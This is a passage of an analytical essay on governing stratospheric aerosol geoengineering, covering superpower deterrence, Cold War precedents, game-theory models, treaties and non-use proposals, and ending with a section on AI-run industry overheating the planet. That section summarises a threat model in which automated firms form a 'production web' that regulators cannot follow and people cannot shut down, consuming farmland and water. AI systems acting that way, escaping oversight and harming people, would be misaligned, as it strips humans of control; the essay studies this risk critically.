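The likely result therefore depends on what the two superpowers want. If both favour a programme, it will probably happen, and nobody else could stop it. If both oppose it, it probably will not. If they disagree, Horton and colleagues say the outcome is unpredictable and warn that the dispute, added to existing quarrels over trade, technology and military bases, could help start a war. Neither government has an official position on SAI. If neither felt strongly, the other capable states would have more freedom to act.

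### Three Cold War precedents

Horton and colleagues test this pattern against three Cold War disputes over activities that could have harmed a shared environment.

The first concerns research in Antarctica, which both superpowers wanted to continue. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty set aside seven countries' territorial claims there so that it could. Argentina, Chile and Australia resisted, fearing for their claims, but gave way after the Soviet Union tacitly accepted the arrangement and the United States publicly pressed them. Few people thought the research was dangerous, so this is only a weak guide to how countries would react to a change in the climate.

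Nuclear testing is a closer parallel because fallout crossed borders. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, and nearly a hundred other countries had signed by the time the treaty took effect. France and China refused, but both eventually moved their tests underground in response to pressure from public opinion and other governments, apparently with American technical help.

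The paper cites this as evidence that joint opposition from the superpowers works. But it worked slowly. France announced the change only in 1974 and China in 1980. In 11 to 17 years, a programme at the pace the paper describes would cool the planet by roughly 0.5 to 0.9°C, and stopping it would then be dangerous in itself. France and China could also keep developing their weapons underground, whereas a country that wanted rapid relief from extreme heat would have no equally good alternative.

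The third case is Project West Ford, an American plan to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. Astronomers objected, and the Soviet Union proposed that states should be able to veto one another's space experiments. After the first launch failed in 1961, the Soviets threatened to destroy any second belt by sending needles around the Earth in the opposite direction. The United States evidently did not believe the threat. It launched again in May 1963, and the experiment succeeded.

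Later that year, both sides accepted a compromise that required consultation but gave nobody a veto. Communications satellites soon made the needles obsolete. The paper describes the outcome as inconclusive, but the United States carried out the experiment its rival had tried to prevent. This suggests a superpower may be able to act unilaterally even when the other superpower objects.

Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and the authors claim only that the cases make the argument plausible. The cases better support the claim that superpowers can restrain weaker states than the claim that they can restrain each other.

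### Sanctions, force and counter-geoengineering

Sanctions work only if other countries are willing to impose them, and their willingness would probably depend on how much cooling the operator chose. Rickels and colleagues estimate that about 116 countries would be free riders. These countries would have little reason to punish a state that provided moderate cooling at its own expense, but much more reason if it went on to cool the planet too far. Sanctions may therefore be better at limiting excessive cooling than at preventing a state from starting alone.

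Bombing a few airbases early in a programme might end it with little effect on the climate. Once the programme had masked a lot of warming, destroying the fleet could cause termination shock, which would harm the attacker too. The threat of military force is therefore most credible in the early years, when the cooling is still small and other governments have the least reason to go to war over it.

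Counter-geoengineering would let opponents respond without attacking anyone's territory. Andy Parker, Horton and Keith described two forms of it in 2018. One would offset the cooling with a warming agent, such as a strong greenhouse gas, and the other would remove or disable the reflective particles. Nobody has shown that either would work on a large scale.

Using game theory, Heyen and colleagues found that the ability to counteract cooling prevents the free-driver outcome, but not always with good results. Countries may counteract each other's interventions, agree to abstain, or deploy together, depending on how far apart their preferred temperatures are.

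Niklas Lehmann's model in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* shows why a contest can be so wasteful. A hot bloc wants the planet 2°C cooler and a cold bloc wants it 1°C warmer. Each chooses an intervention g, which is negative for cooling and positive for warming, and the temperature change T is the sum of the two. If a bloc's preferred change is T*, its loss is

(T* − T)² + z(g₁² + g₂²).

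The first term measures how far the temperature is from the bloc's preferred temperature. The second measures the danger of geoengineering itself, where z is how risky the blocs believe it to be. Each bloc does best by intervening until the added risk of doing slightly more would equal the benefit of moving closer to its preferred temperature, which happens when g = (T* − T)/z.

With z = 1, the hot bloc applies 1.67°C of cooling and the cold bloc applies 1.33°C of warming. Together they intervene by 3°C, but the planet cools by only 0.33°C. If the blocs had cooperated, they could have reached the same temperature with a ninth of the intervention.

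Applying Lehmann's formula to other possible outcomes shows how much each bloc would lose.

| Outcome | Temperature change | Hot bloc's loss | Cold bloc's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hot bloc can intervene | −1°C | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Both intervene without an agreement | −0.33°C | 7.33 | 6.33 | 13.67 |
| Both abstain | 0°C | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both cool together | −0.33°C | 2.83 | 1.83 | 4.67 |

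The contest leaves both blocs worse off than doing nothing, and leaves the cold bloc worse off than if it had no means of resisting. The cold bloc would still be tempted to resist, because countering the hot bloc's cooling would reduce its loss from 5 to 3 if that cooling stayed at 1°C. But the hot bloc would then add more cooling, and the two would escalate. The ability to counteract therefore helps only if it leads the blocs to an agreement before they use it.

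Such an agreement can be stable in Lehmann's model, where the blocs face the same choice repeatedly and return to the contest for good if either breaks the agreement. The most stable agreement aims for the temperature that the contest would have produced, but reaches it at much lower cost. With z = 1, neither bloc gains by cheating as long as it gives the next period at least 20% of the weight it gives the present one, however extreme the blocs' preferences are. Greater perceived risk makes agreements less stable, because both blocs would intervene less in a contest, making a return to it a milder threat. At z = 10, the required weight rises to about 31%.

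These results depend on the cold bloc being able to warm the planet as easily as the hot bloc can cool it. If warming were much harder than cooling, the outcome would move back towards the first row of the table. Lehmann also notes that the incentives would change radically if a country could break an agreement unnoticed. A country could probably not hide a large fleet of aircraft, but it might more easily hide emissions of a warming gas.

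The Soviet threat to counteract the American needles in Project West Ford failed when the United States did not believe it. To make such a threat credible, a country that wanted to deter cooling would probably have to develop and test its countermeasure first, which could alarm others as much as a geoengineering programme would. *Challenges and Opportunities of Solar Geoengineering for Climate Governance* (Furini and Finus, 2026) reviews the wider literature on when countries might avoid or reduce the free-driver problem.

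### Balloons, existing jets and small beginnings

The restraint argument is strongest for a fast global programme with a new fleet. Its critics have looked for other ways an actor could begin geoengineering.

Reynolds and Wagner conclude that cooling by swarms of small balloons is technically possible and affordable for activist groups or individuals, and that governments might find such a campaign too costly and complex to control. A state could also tolerate or secretly sponsor one, which would make it harder for others to decide whom to punish.

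Balloons seem unlikely to produce substantial cooling. MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare* reports that Reynolds and Wagner themselves consider the scenario unlikely, and mentions a hundred million balloons. To lift the 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide needed each year for 1°C of cooling, each of those balloons would have to carry 100 kg. The political scientist David Victor told the magazine that new laws would probably stop most people in North America and Europe from taking part, and that state-backed programmes were the more realistic risk elsewhere.

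Very small releases have already happened. According to Noema, the startup Make Sunsets began launching balloons in April 2022. These releases probably matter more as a provocation than for any effect on temperature.

Existing jets are a more serious challenge to the argument. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* notes that modified aircraft could carry out a programme over the polar regions. In Duffey and colleagues' simulation, releasing 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year at about 13 km, around 60° north and south during each hemisphere's spring and summer, cooled the planet by about 0.6°C. Each tonne cooled the planet only around a third as much as it would if released higher up in the subtropics, so an operator could do without new aircraft but would need far more sulphur for the same cooling.

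Using existing large jets removes much of the manufacturers' power to prevent deployment, because airlines and leasing companies already trade them. The operator would still need runways, maintenance, spare parts and permission to fly, all of which governments can withhold. Smith argues in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) that a single fleet could serve both poles, moving between them with the seasons, and that only the largest economies could afford the upfront cost of a polar programme. Existing jets might therefore bring deployment forward by years without making it affordable for many more small states or companies.

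An operator could also start small. Horton, Smith and Keith acknowledge that a programme might be large enough to affect the stratosphere worldwide but small enough for its operator to deny causing significant harm to other countries. All ten states on their list could begin such a programme, and it might not worry the superpowers enough to provoke a response. Horton, Smith and Keith also suggest that governments' positions would change once the programme was under way, which could make expansion either easier or harder.

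The largest gap in the restraint argument is gradual deployment. A state that planned to cool the planet by 1°C in 25 years would give its opponents a clear reason to unite, but if it began with a hundredth of that amount and slowly increased it, they might never have an obvious moment to do so.

### Two capable powers could still be free drivers

Even if the argument holds, it leaves two states that might be able to impose their preferred temperature on the rest of the world. How much safer it is to have only two such states depends on what those two want. In the earlier example, five actors wanted 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3°C of cooling. Suppose only two of them, chosen at random, could act. The actor that wanted 3°C would be in four of the ten possible pairs, and in those cases free driving would still produce 3°C of cooling. The average across all ten pairs would be 1.9°C.

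The two actual superpowers may produce a better outcome than a random pair of countries would. Rickels and colleagues estimated that by 2060 the United States would want roughly the amount of cooling that maximises world output, so an American free driver might not overshoot by much. But a superpower could also support a hotter ally that wanted more cooling, and the other superpower might then be unable to stop the programme without risking a wider conflict.

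A superpower might want a large programme for reasons unrelated to temperature. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, argues that an exclusive and conspicuous form of SAI could advertise a country's power, which would make bigger deployments more likely. Möller and Young, in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, urge researchers to pay more attention to rivalry. If prestige matters this much, a government might accept sanctions that would otherwise deter it.

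## Competing proposals for governing solar geoengineering

Deterrence may not stop a superpower from going ahead over its rival's objections, and a programme that starts small may never give its opponents an obvious moment to act. Written rules could help with the second problem by defining in advance what counts as going too far. No binding international rule yet does this for SAI, and governments and researchers disagree about what such a rule should forbid.

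### Three treaties and their gaps

The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) forbids its parties to use environmental modification against one another for military or other hostile purposes if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Governments negotiated it after the United States seeded clouds over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War. A large SAI programme would easily meet the threshold for effects, since the negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. But the treaty expressly protects peaceful uses, so a government that cooled the planet to save its own people from heat could say it was complying, even if a neighbour's rains failed.

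The neighbour could complain to the UN Security Council, but five of the ten states that could build an SAI fleet hold vetoes there, and one of them, France, has never joined ENMOD. ENMOD might matter more if governments came to see SAI as a weapon. Planetary Security Initiative's *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026), a summary of a French defence study, warns that other states may struggle to tell climate motives from military ones, and so may treat a well-meant programme as hostile.

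The Convention on Biological Diversity deals with geoengineering more directly. In 2010 its members adopted decision X/33, which asks governments to allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until it has an adequate scientific basis and they have considered the risks. It exempts small, controlled scientific studies. Campaigners often call the decision a moratorium, but Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, makes the weaker claim that it "discourages" large-scale geoengineering. The text only invites governments to consider its guidance, so a government that ignored it would break no treaty obligation. The United States has never ratified the convention.

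Members reaffirmed the 2010 wording in a November 2024 decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024). The campaign organisation ETC Group (2024) celebrated the result as historic, but said Saudi Arabia alone had forced the others to delete a draft paragraph expressing deep concern about uncontrolled field experiments. The members met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions. The scientific topics listed in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) include forests, invasive species and synthetic biology but not geoengineering, so the 2010 wording probably still stands.

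A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, which controls dumping at sea, comes closest to a binding rule. It would forbid listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless a government had approved them as genuine research. The list so far contains only ocean fertilisation, which means adding nutrients to the sea to feed plankton. The amendment takes effect once two-thirds of the parties accept it, and by 2025 only about half a dozen of more than 50 had done so. Even in force, it would not cover aircraft releasing sulphur 20 km up. It might eventually cover marine cloud brightening, in which ships spray sea salt to whiten low clouds, because the parties agreed in 2023 to examine that technique.

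### Failed resolutions and American state bans

Two attempts to start a wider discussion failed at the UN Environment Assembly, which is open to every UN member. In 2019 Switzerland and several partners asked for an assessment of geoengineering and its governance, but the United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering. It withdrew the proposal after African countries pushed for the assembly to move towards an agreement not to use the technology and other countries refused.

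*UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that no government tabled another resolution on solar geoengineering at the next assembly, in December 2025, although delegates and campaigners discussed it in corridors and side events. The assembly meets every two years, so its next regular session is due in late 2027.

Some American states have passed their own bans. In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances meant to alter temperature, weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made it a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. *Bipartisan Backlash Against Geoengineering and Carbon Removal in the United States* (McBride, 2025) describes resistance from both parties. Part of this resistance has little to do with SAI. Talati notes that some people want to ban "chemtrails", chemicals that, according to a debunked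 conspiracy theory, airliners spray to control the weather.

State bans carry penalties, which the treaties lack, but they apply only within the state. Florida and Louisiana lie near 30° north, one of the latitudes that climate modellers favour for injection, but an American programme could fly from Texas, Hawaii or a base abroad instead. After the startup Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico, the Mexican government announced in 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments.

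### Forbidding deployment altogether

In 2022 a group of scholars proposed an international Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would refuse public funding for the technology, ban outdoor experiments and grant no patents. Governments would also promise never to deploy the technology, even if someone else developed it, and to oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies. Hundreds of researchers have since signed the scholars' open letter.

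The campaign's case is mainly political. Running SAI fairly would require governments to agree on a temperature, compensate countries that lost rainfall and keep the programme going through decades of elections and wars, and the campaign argues that no existing institution could manage this. The UN climate talks include every country but have no power to enforce a decision. The Security Council has that power, but any of its five permanent members can veto its use. A supermajority vote of the kind Weitzman proposed would need an assembly that the great powers were willing to obey, and no such assembly exists.

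Recent diplomacy supports this pessimism, suggesting that governments are unlikely to agree on a global temperature. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) notes that the UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision. At the 2025 environment assembly, governments could not even agree to adopt the summary of the UN's own flagship report on the state of the environment.

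The University of Amsterdam article also reports a legal argument that the duty of precaution in international law favours non-use. That seems too strong as a general conclusion. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, governments should not delay measures against serious climate damage merely because the science is uncertain, and a country facing lethal heat could cite the same principle in favour of SAI.

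A ban demands less of institutions than a deployment programme does, though institutions too weak to run a programme may also be too weak to enforce a ban. Under a ban, governments would not have to choose a temperature or keep paying for flights. Any release would be a violation, so opponents of gradual deployment would have a clear reason to object to the first hundredth of a degree of cooling.

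The choice between a ban and a shared programme depends heavily on how often each would fail. In the earlier example of five actors who want between 0 and 3°C of cooling, the total squared loss is 12.5 with no cooling, 5.3 with cooling set at the average of their preferences and 21.5 with a free driver. Suppose a ban always holds, while an agreed programme sometimes ends in free driving. The programme still has the lower expected loss unless that happens more than 44% of the time. If the ban also ends in free driving 20% of the time, the threshold rises to 56%.

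With Weitzman's linear losses, where too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, the result reverses. The best vote gives a loss of 5.5, no cooling gives 6 and free driving gives 27. A reliable ban is then better than a programme with even a 3% chance of ending in free driving. Someone who fears too much cooling can therefore favour a ban without thinking moderate cooling would be harmful.

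None of the five commitments penalizes a government that refuses to comply. They would work mainly by denying everyone the technology, since a would-be free driver would have less to build on without earlier funding or tests. That might hold back a state that needed foreign aircraft, provided all ten capable states joined. It would do much less to stop a state that had its own aerospace industry and expected mass deaths from heat. Private investors could also keep funding research. Refusing patents would reduce their profits but might also increase secrecy, because an inventor must publish a design to patent it.

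Support for non-use extends beyond academics in rich countries to African environment ministers. According to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, the ministers had already called in 2023 for a global mechanism to prevent use. Hassan and Thompson found more varied opinions among the campaigners and young people they met in Nairobi. Some wanted a ban, while others feared that refusing to discuss the subject would leave the decision to more powerful countries. These conversations were informal, so they carry less weight than the position of ministers, who speak for governments.

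### Research first, under public oversight

Hassan and Thompson work for DSG, an organisation that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering. They respond to the non-use campaign that "non-use cannot mean non-knowledge". A country that knows nothing about SAI cannot tell whether a neighbour's programme caused its drought, and cannot judge a company's claim that its particle is safe. In a crisis, a frightened government might also deploy an untested method.

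Talati, who founded DSG, adds that if researchers cannot work openly, companies and armed forces will do the research in private. She compares the situation with AI, where products spread before shared global rules existed. She discloses that she sits on the oversight committee of ARIA, a British government research agency, and sat on the one for Harvard's SCoPEx experiment.

SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment, shows how hard oversight can be. Researchers proposed in 2014 to release a few kilograms of particles from a balloon, less than an ordinary flight emits. Harvard appointed an independent committee in 2019, when the project was already well advanced. Sami leaders in northern Sweden opposed a test of the balloon platform that would have released no particles, and the team called off the test in 2021. Harvard cancelled the whole experiment in 2024.

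A University of Washington team took the opposite approach in Alameda, California. It checked that spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier was legal, but told residents and local officials little until the work had begun. The city council stopped the experiment, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. SCoPEx failed despite having a formal committee, and the lack of early consultation contributed to the failure in Alameda. Talati concludes that projects need shared rules from the start instead of inventing their own.

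ARIA has gone further than either. It is funding 22 projects, five of which include small outdoor experiments, and its committee supervises them but has no authority over anyone else's research. Scholars proposed general principles for such work at Oxford in 2009, and the American Geophysical Union published an ethical framework in 2024. Talati says no international body is both able and willing to turn principles like these into enforceable rules.

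Opponents reply that research is not neutral because it creates careers, equipment and organisations that give people an interest in continuing it, and Hassan and Thompson accept this. Research also has limits that better oversight cannot remove. A test with a kilogram of particles can teach researchers something about chemistry, but nothing about how a large programme would affect the monsoon. According to the introduction to Lazard's collection for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, nobody can predict regional effects precisely, partly because models differ and partly because the climate fluctuates naturally. Research can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from differences between models, so countries may still disagree about who would be harmed.

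Research can make a rash deployment less likely by reducing errors of judgment, but it can also raise the risk by enabling more actors to deploy. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, ten actors, each with a 5% chance of error, created a 40% risk that at least one would wrongly go ahead. Research that halved each actor's chance of error would reduce this risk to 22%, but if it also increased the number of actors able to deploy to 20, the risk would return to 40%. Research into side effects therefore looks safer than research into cheaper aircraft or better particles, which would enable more actors to deploy.

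Neither kind would restrain a true free driver, because its preference does not rest on a mistake. Research would help the other countries detect its flights and show who had suffered from them.

Not everyone who would have to accept limits on research wants them. In October 2026, the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy organised a three-day Global Risk and Stabilization Summit in Reykjavik, attended by more than 250 people from six continents. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found participants deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, written by two people who attended, reports that some participants wanted to speed up the field with fewer constraints, and that people from poorer and climate-vulnerable countries made up a small share of attendees.

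A few days earlier, Reykjavik had hosted the much larger Arctic Circle Assembly, where at least six sessions touched on solar geoengineering. Participants asked who could consent to Arctic research on behalf of the people who live there. DSG heard less about this at the summit, where discussion was more technical. The difference is worrying because the summit brought together the funders and researchers who will decide which experiments go ahead.

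### Talks between the United States and China

A narrower proposal would start with the two states that could carry out SAI despite strong opposition. Its main attraction is that they need not first agree on whether SAI is a good idea. If both want to prevent it, they can jointly deter everyone else, and if both want it, they can share the work and avoid cancelling out each other's efforts. Talks might also give two rivals a subject on which their interests partly coincide.

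They could begin by promising to notify each other before any large release and to share measurements. The dispute over American copper needles in orbit ended similarly in 1963, with a duty to consult but no veto. Agreements in Lehmann's two-bloc model last only if each side can detect cheating, which shared measurements would help them do.

An agreement between two actors could improve the result for the group as a whole. In the five-actor example, if only the actors wanting 1 and 3°C could deploy and they settled on 2°C, the total squared loss would be 8.5, much lower than under free driving but higher than if all five preferences were averaged. The actor wanting 3°C would accept this only if the other could make acting alone worse for it than compromising.

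The Wire China (2022) judged cooperation between the two countries on geoengineering to be poor, and quoted a 2021 American intelligence assessment that the chance of countries testing and deploying it unilaterally was growing. *Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar, 2026) describes both governments as beginning to treat control of the atmosphere as a matter of national security. Some American commentators argue that Washington cannot leave such a capability to its rivals. A government that thinks this way may see talks as a way to slow its opponent down.

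It is still unclear what the two governments really want. Lazard's collection addresses this gap with six articles on how particular states and influential industries see geoengineering. It deliberately avoids "stylized strategic dilemmas", a description that fits the free-driver model well. This is a useful correction because the model takes preferences as given, and the success of any talks depends on them. But the articles rely on positions inferred from public information while governments were still forming their views, so the findings could date quickly.

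Of all the proposals, this one has the most convincing way to make a third country comply, because the superpowers could threaten that country's trade, finance and supplies. It has almost no way to make one of the superpowers comply. It would also leave everyone else without a say, including the hot countries with most at stake. Those countries might accept being overruled to prevent a dangerous programme, but they would have much less reason to accept it if the two superpowers chose a temperature that suited themselves.

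### Private development for sale to governments

Companies could develop the technology and leave governments to decide whether to buy it. Stardust has raised $60 million, not far short of the roughly £57 million budget for ARIA's whole programme. Supporters can argue that investors are paying for work most governments have avoided, and that a purpose-made particle might have fewer side effects than sulphate. If a company sold only to governments, elected leaders would still decide whether to use the product.

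A company earns nothing from a decision not to deploy solar geoengineering. Talati notes that Stardust began lobbying the American government before publishing any peer-reviewed research. The French study raises the concern that private developers are tying it to a broader ideology of faster technological progress and weakening Europe's ability to make its own choices.

A supplier could also gain power over the government buying its particles. Once a programme had masked a degree of warming, the government could not stop buying without risking termination shock, so a single company that held the patents and owned the factories could charge almost any price. The government could limit the supplier's power by licensing several producers or stockpiling sulphur, but it would have to do so before the first flight.

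The only safeguard private supply offers against a free driver is the chance to refuse a sale. The company's home government could block exports, as it could with aircraft engines. This might work for a synthetic particle, which would require a massive new supply chain, according to the French study. But a state that could not buy the particle could use sulphur instead. Successful companies might even increase the number of potential free drivers by selling to states that could not have developed the technology themselves.

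### Politics in 2036 and the need to know who is flying

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has examined how proposals like these might fare under pressure. Its report, *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), by Trish Lavery, sets out four scenarios for 2036, all of which assume that emissions stay close to their current path. More than 250 people contributed through interviews, workshops and a separate assessment by 22 experts. ARIA paid for the work.

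In these scenarios, alliances based on shared values, anger over the cost of living, self-defence and rivalry affect the outcome more than climate science does. In an earlier presentation, *Using strategic foresight to bridge the SRM science-diplomacy divide*, Scharf and Lavery (2025) also judged a globally coordinated, science-led deployment unlikely this decade. Scenarios cannot show how probable any of this is, but they suggest that rules designed for calm, well-informed governments could fail when governments most need them.

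The experts also found that a defensible programme would need faster emission cuts and a credible way to end it. That is a sensible standard for a coalition that wants public approval, but a free driver would not have to meet it. A state desperate to reduce deaths from heat might start a programme with no plan for ending it.

Lavery's study recommends independent monitoring of the atmosphere, which every camp could support. Supporters of a ban need it to catch violations, and the superpowers would need it to trust each other. A few states now control most of the satellites and data, so the French study urges the European Union to build its own detection systems. A country that depended on a rival's satellites might not believe the evidence.

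Monitoring would be especially useful if a programme started gradually. Based on the Royal Society's estimates, a programme a hundredth of the size needed for 1°C of cooling would release about 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from about 18 flights a day. Satellites can detect volcanic clouds containing that much sulphur dioxide. Proving that a thin, steady supply of sulphate came from aircraft would be harder, and other governments would probably need flight records or air samples as well.

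*Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Matthew Waxman, Robert Yahav, Amyad Spector and Doron Kushnir, 2026) argues that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. Spector co-founded Stardust, which is developing such a particle and would benefit if governments accepted the argument. The argument may still be correct, because a particle with no natural source should be easier to trace than sulphate, which volcanoes also produce. But easier tracing would help identify only operators who used the engineered particle, and an operator that wanted to hide would choose sulphate.

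## The view that AI-run industry would change the climate regardless of people

The proposals for governing solar geoengineering assume that someone has decided to change the climate, and that other people can bargain with, monitor or punish that actor. An industry run by AI systems might change the climate without anyone deciding to, by growing until its heat and land use altered the planet. It might also do so deliberately, if its machines worked better in conditions that harm people.

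The claim about growth requires only that the industry expand and ignore the damage. The claim about deliberate change requires that the industry prefer a different climate and be able to impose it, which would make it a free driver. Published arguments support the first claim much better than the second.

### How an industry could build itself

Today's factories need people to run them, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI systems and robots could do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction, including making more robots, industry could use most of its output to expand. Some writers on AI call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

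People who hold this view expect AI-run industry to grow in stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold by bringing ordinary workers and firms closer to the productivity of the best ones. Robots would then replace the workers, and growth would depend on how quickly machines could make more machines. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as fruit flies do.

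American manufacturing gives a rough idea of how fast the robot stage could grow. Each year it produces value equal to about half its physical capital, so if all of it became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to one year. But manufacturers also depend on mines, railways and power companies, which would have to expand at the same pace. A doubling time of about a year is plausible but far from certain, and it could shorten as experience made robots cheaper.

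At that speed, industry would soon be large enough to affect the climate. A hundred trillion robots, each using 100 watts (about as much as a human body), would need 10,000 terawatts, more than 500 times the energy people use today. Growing from 100,000 robots to that number would take 30 doublings.

### Growth through competition, with no AI seizing power

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how people could lose control of the world without any single AI system taking it over. In the main story, companies adopt AI software that manages staff and makes business decisions. The companies that automate most make deals faster, and the others have to copy them or fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that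 needs nothing from companies outside it.

For a long time people have little reason to object, because the web of companies sells them plenty of cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and courts that judge harm by consumer prices find none. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the web and cannot shut it down. It then gradually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

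Critch tells several versions of the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition drives the process, whichever company takes each step. Making one company's AI safer would not stop the process, since a less careful rival could take that company's place. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving AI systems better goals.

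One objection is that a fully automated company could still serve its shareholders, who need farmland and oxygen like everyone else, so competition would not explain why it worked against them. This is a good reply to the idea that automation by itself makes companies hostile, but it is weaker for damage that spreads across the whole planet. Suppose a company produces 1% of the industrial heat that is warming the world by 1°C. If it closed down, its shareholders would lose their whole investment and the planet would cool by only 0.01°C. Even companies that served their owners perfectly could therefore overheat the Earth unless governments limited all of them together.

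Heating through growth is therefore a free-rider problem, like carbon emissions, and a limit on heat would work only if it covered nearly every country. In one of Critch's scenarios, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to loosen theirs too or lose influence.

Industry could plausibly take over two of Critch's three examples, farmland and fresh water, since it already competes with farmers for both. The third, oxygen, is much harder to use up. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in the world, including deposits too expensive to extract today, would consume only about 4% of the oxygen in the air. The carbon dioxide released would do enormous harm long before the loss of oxygen made it hard to breathe.

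### How much heat energy use adds

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it powers a car, a furnace or a computer. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, this waste heat would be comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

Waste heat from human energy use is still tiny. People use about 19 terawatts, which averages about 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface of about 510 trillion square metres. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with a forcing of 2.7 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases, which is nearly 70 times as much. An AI industry that grew by burning coal and gas would do most of its early damage through carbon dioxide. Waste heat matters more for an industry with clean power, because it would warm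 the planet even without emissions.

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, estimated in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that waste heat came to about 0.02 watts per square metre in 1998. Energy use has risen by more than half since then, or a little under 2% a year.

A hundredfold rise from today's level would add about 3.7 watts per square metre, close to the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. To see how much this would warm the planet, start with the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which averages about 238 watts per square metre. In the long run the Earth must radiate away as much energy as it receives, and a warm object radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If waste heat adds Q watts per square metre and the average surface temperature is now 288 kelvin (15°C), the warming is

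288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1].

A hundredfold rise in energy use gives 1.1°C of warming and a thousandfold rise gives about 10°C. The formula holds everything else fixed, including the amount of water vapour in the air. Warmer air would hold more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so the true warming would probably be greater. Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against a more detailed climate simulation of heavily industrialised regions. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming and the simulation gave 0.44–0.54°C.

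### When waste heat would become dangerous

Balbi and Lingam study how long an Earth-like planet could support a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing. They take their thresholds for dangerous warming from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6°C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and 12°C could make large regions uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. With about 42°C of warming, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its water to space.

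The table shows how much energy use would cause each level of warming, according to the formula, and how long it would take to grow to that much from today's 19 terawatts.

| Warming | Possible result | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1°C | Similar forcing to doubled carbon dioxide | 100 times | 230 | 31 | 7 |
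| 6°C | Collapse of biodiversity | 550 times | 315 | 42 | 9 |
| 12°C | Large regions uninhabitable for people | 1,100 times | 350 | 47 | 10 |
| 42°C | Gradual loss of the planet's water | 4,600 times | 420 | 56 | 12 |
| 85°C | Average temperature of 100°C | 12,000 times | 470 | 62 | 14 |

The growth rate matters far more than the exact danger level. At 2% a year, people would have about 120 years between 1.1°C and 12°C of warming to notice the problem and agree on a limit. If energy use doubled annually, they would have less than four years. They would also get little warning from temperature readings, because the oceans take decades to warm fully. The last column shows when industry would release enough heat to cause each level of warming, which would come later.

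Greater efficiency would not delay the problem for long if growth continued. If machines released only a tenth as much heat for the same work, each level of warming would come about 115 years later at 2% growth, but only a little over three years later with annual doubling. Balbi and Lingam find that even 1% growth would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. Slower growth would postpone this, but preventing it would require ending growth on the planet's surface or removing the heat.

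In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that growth of 15% a year would bring the Earth's average temperature to 100°C in 67 years. (This is Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin, not Wake Smith, who studies aircraft for SAI.) The table gives 62 years because it starts from today's average temperature, whereas their result matches a planet that starts at about −18°C, as the Earth would be without its greenhouse effect. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, points out that people could not live on Earth long before it reached 100°C.

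A larger problem with the forecast is that it applies a 15% growth rate to all human energy use from the first year. That rate describes recent growth in AI's electricity use, which Nachtrieb and Smith put at 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's use grew at 15%, it would take about a century to produce the same heat. Nachtrieb and Smith also acknowledge that expensive electricity and better chips could slow the growth. Nobody knows whether AI will grow at 15% a year for even two more decades, so their work is best read as showing what sustained growth would eventually do.

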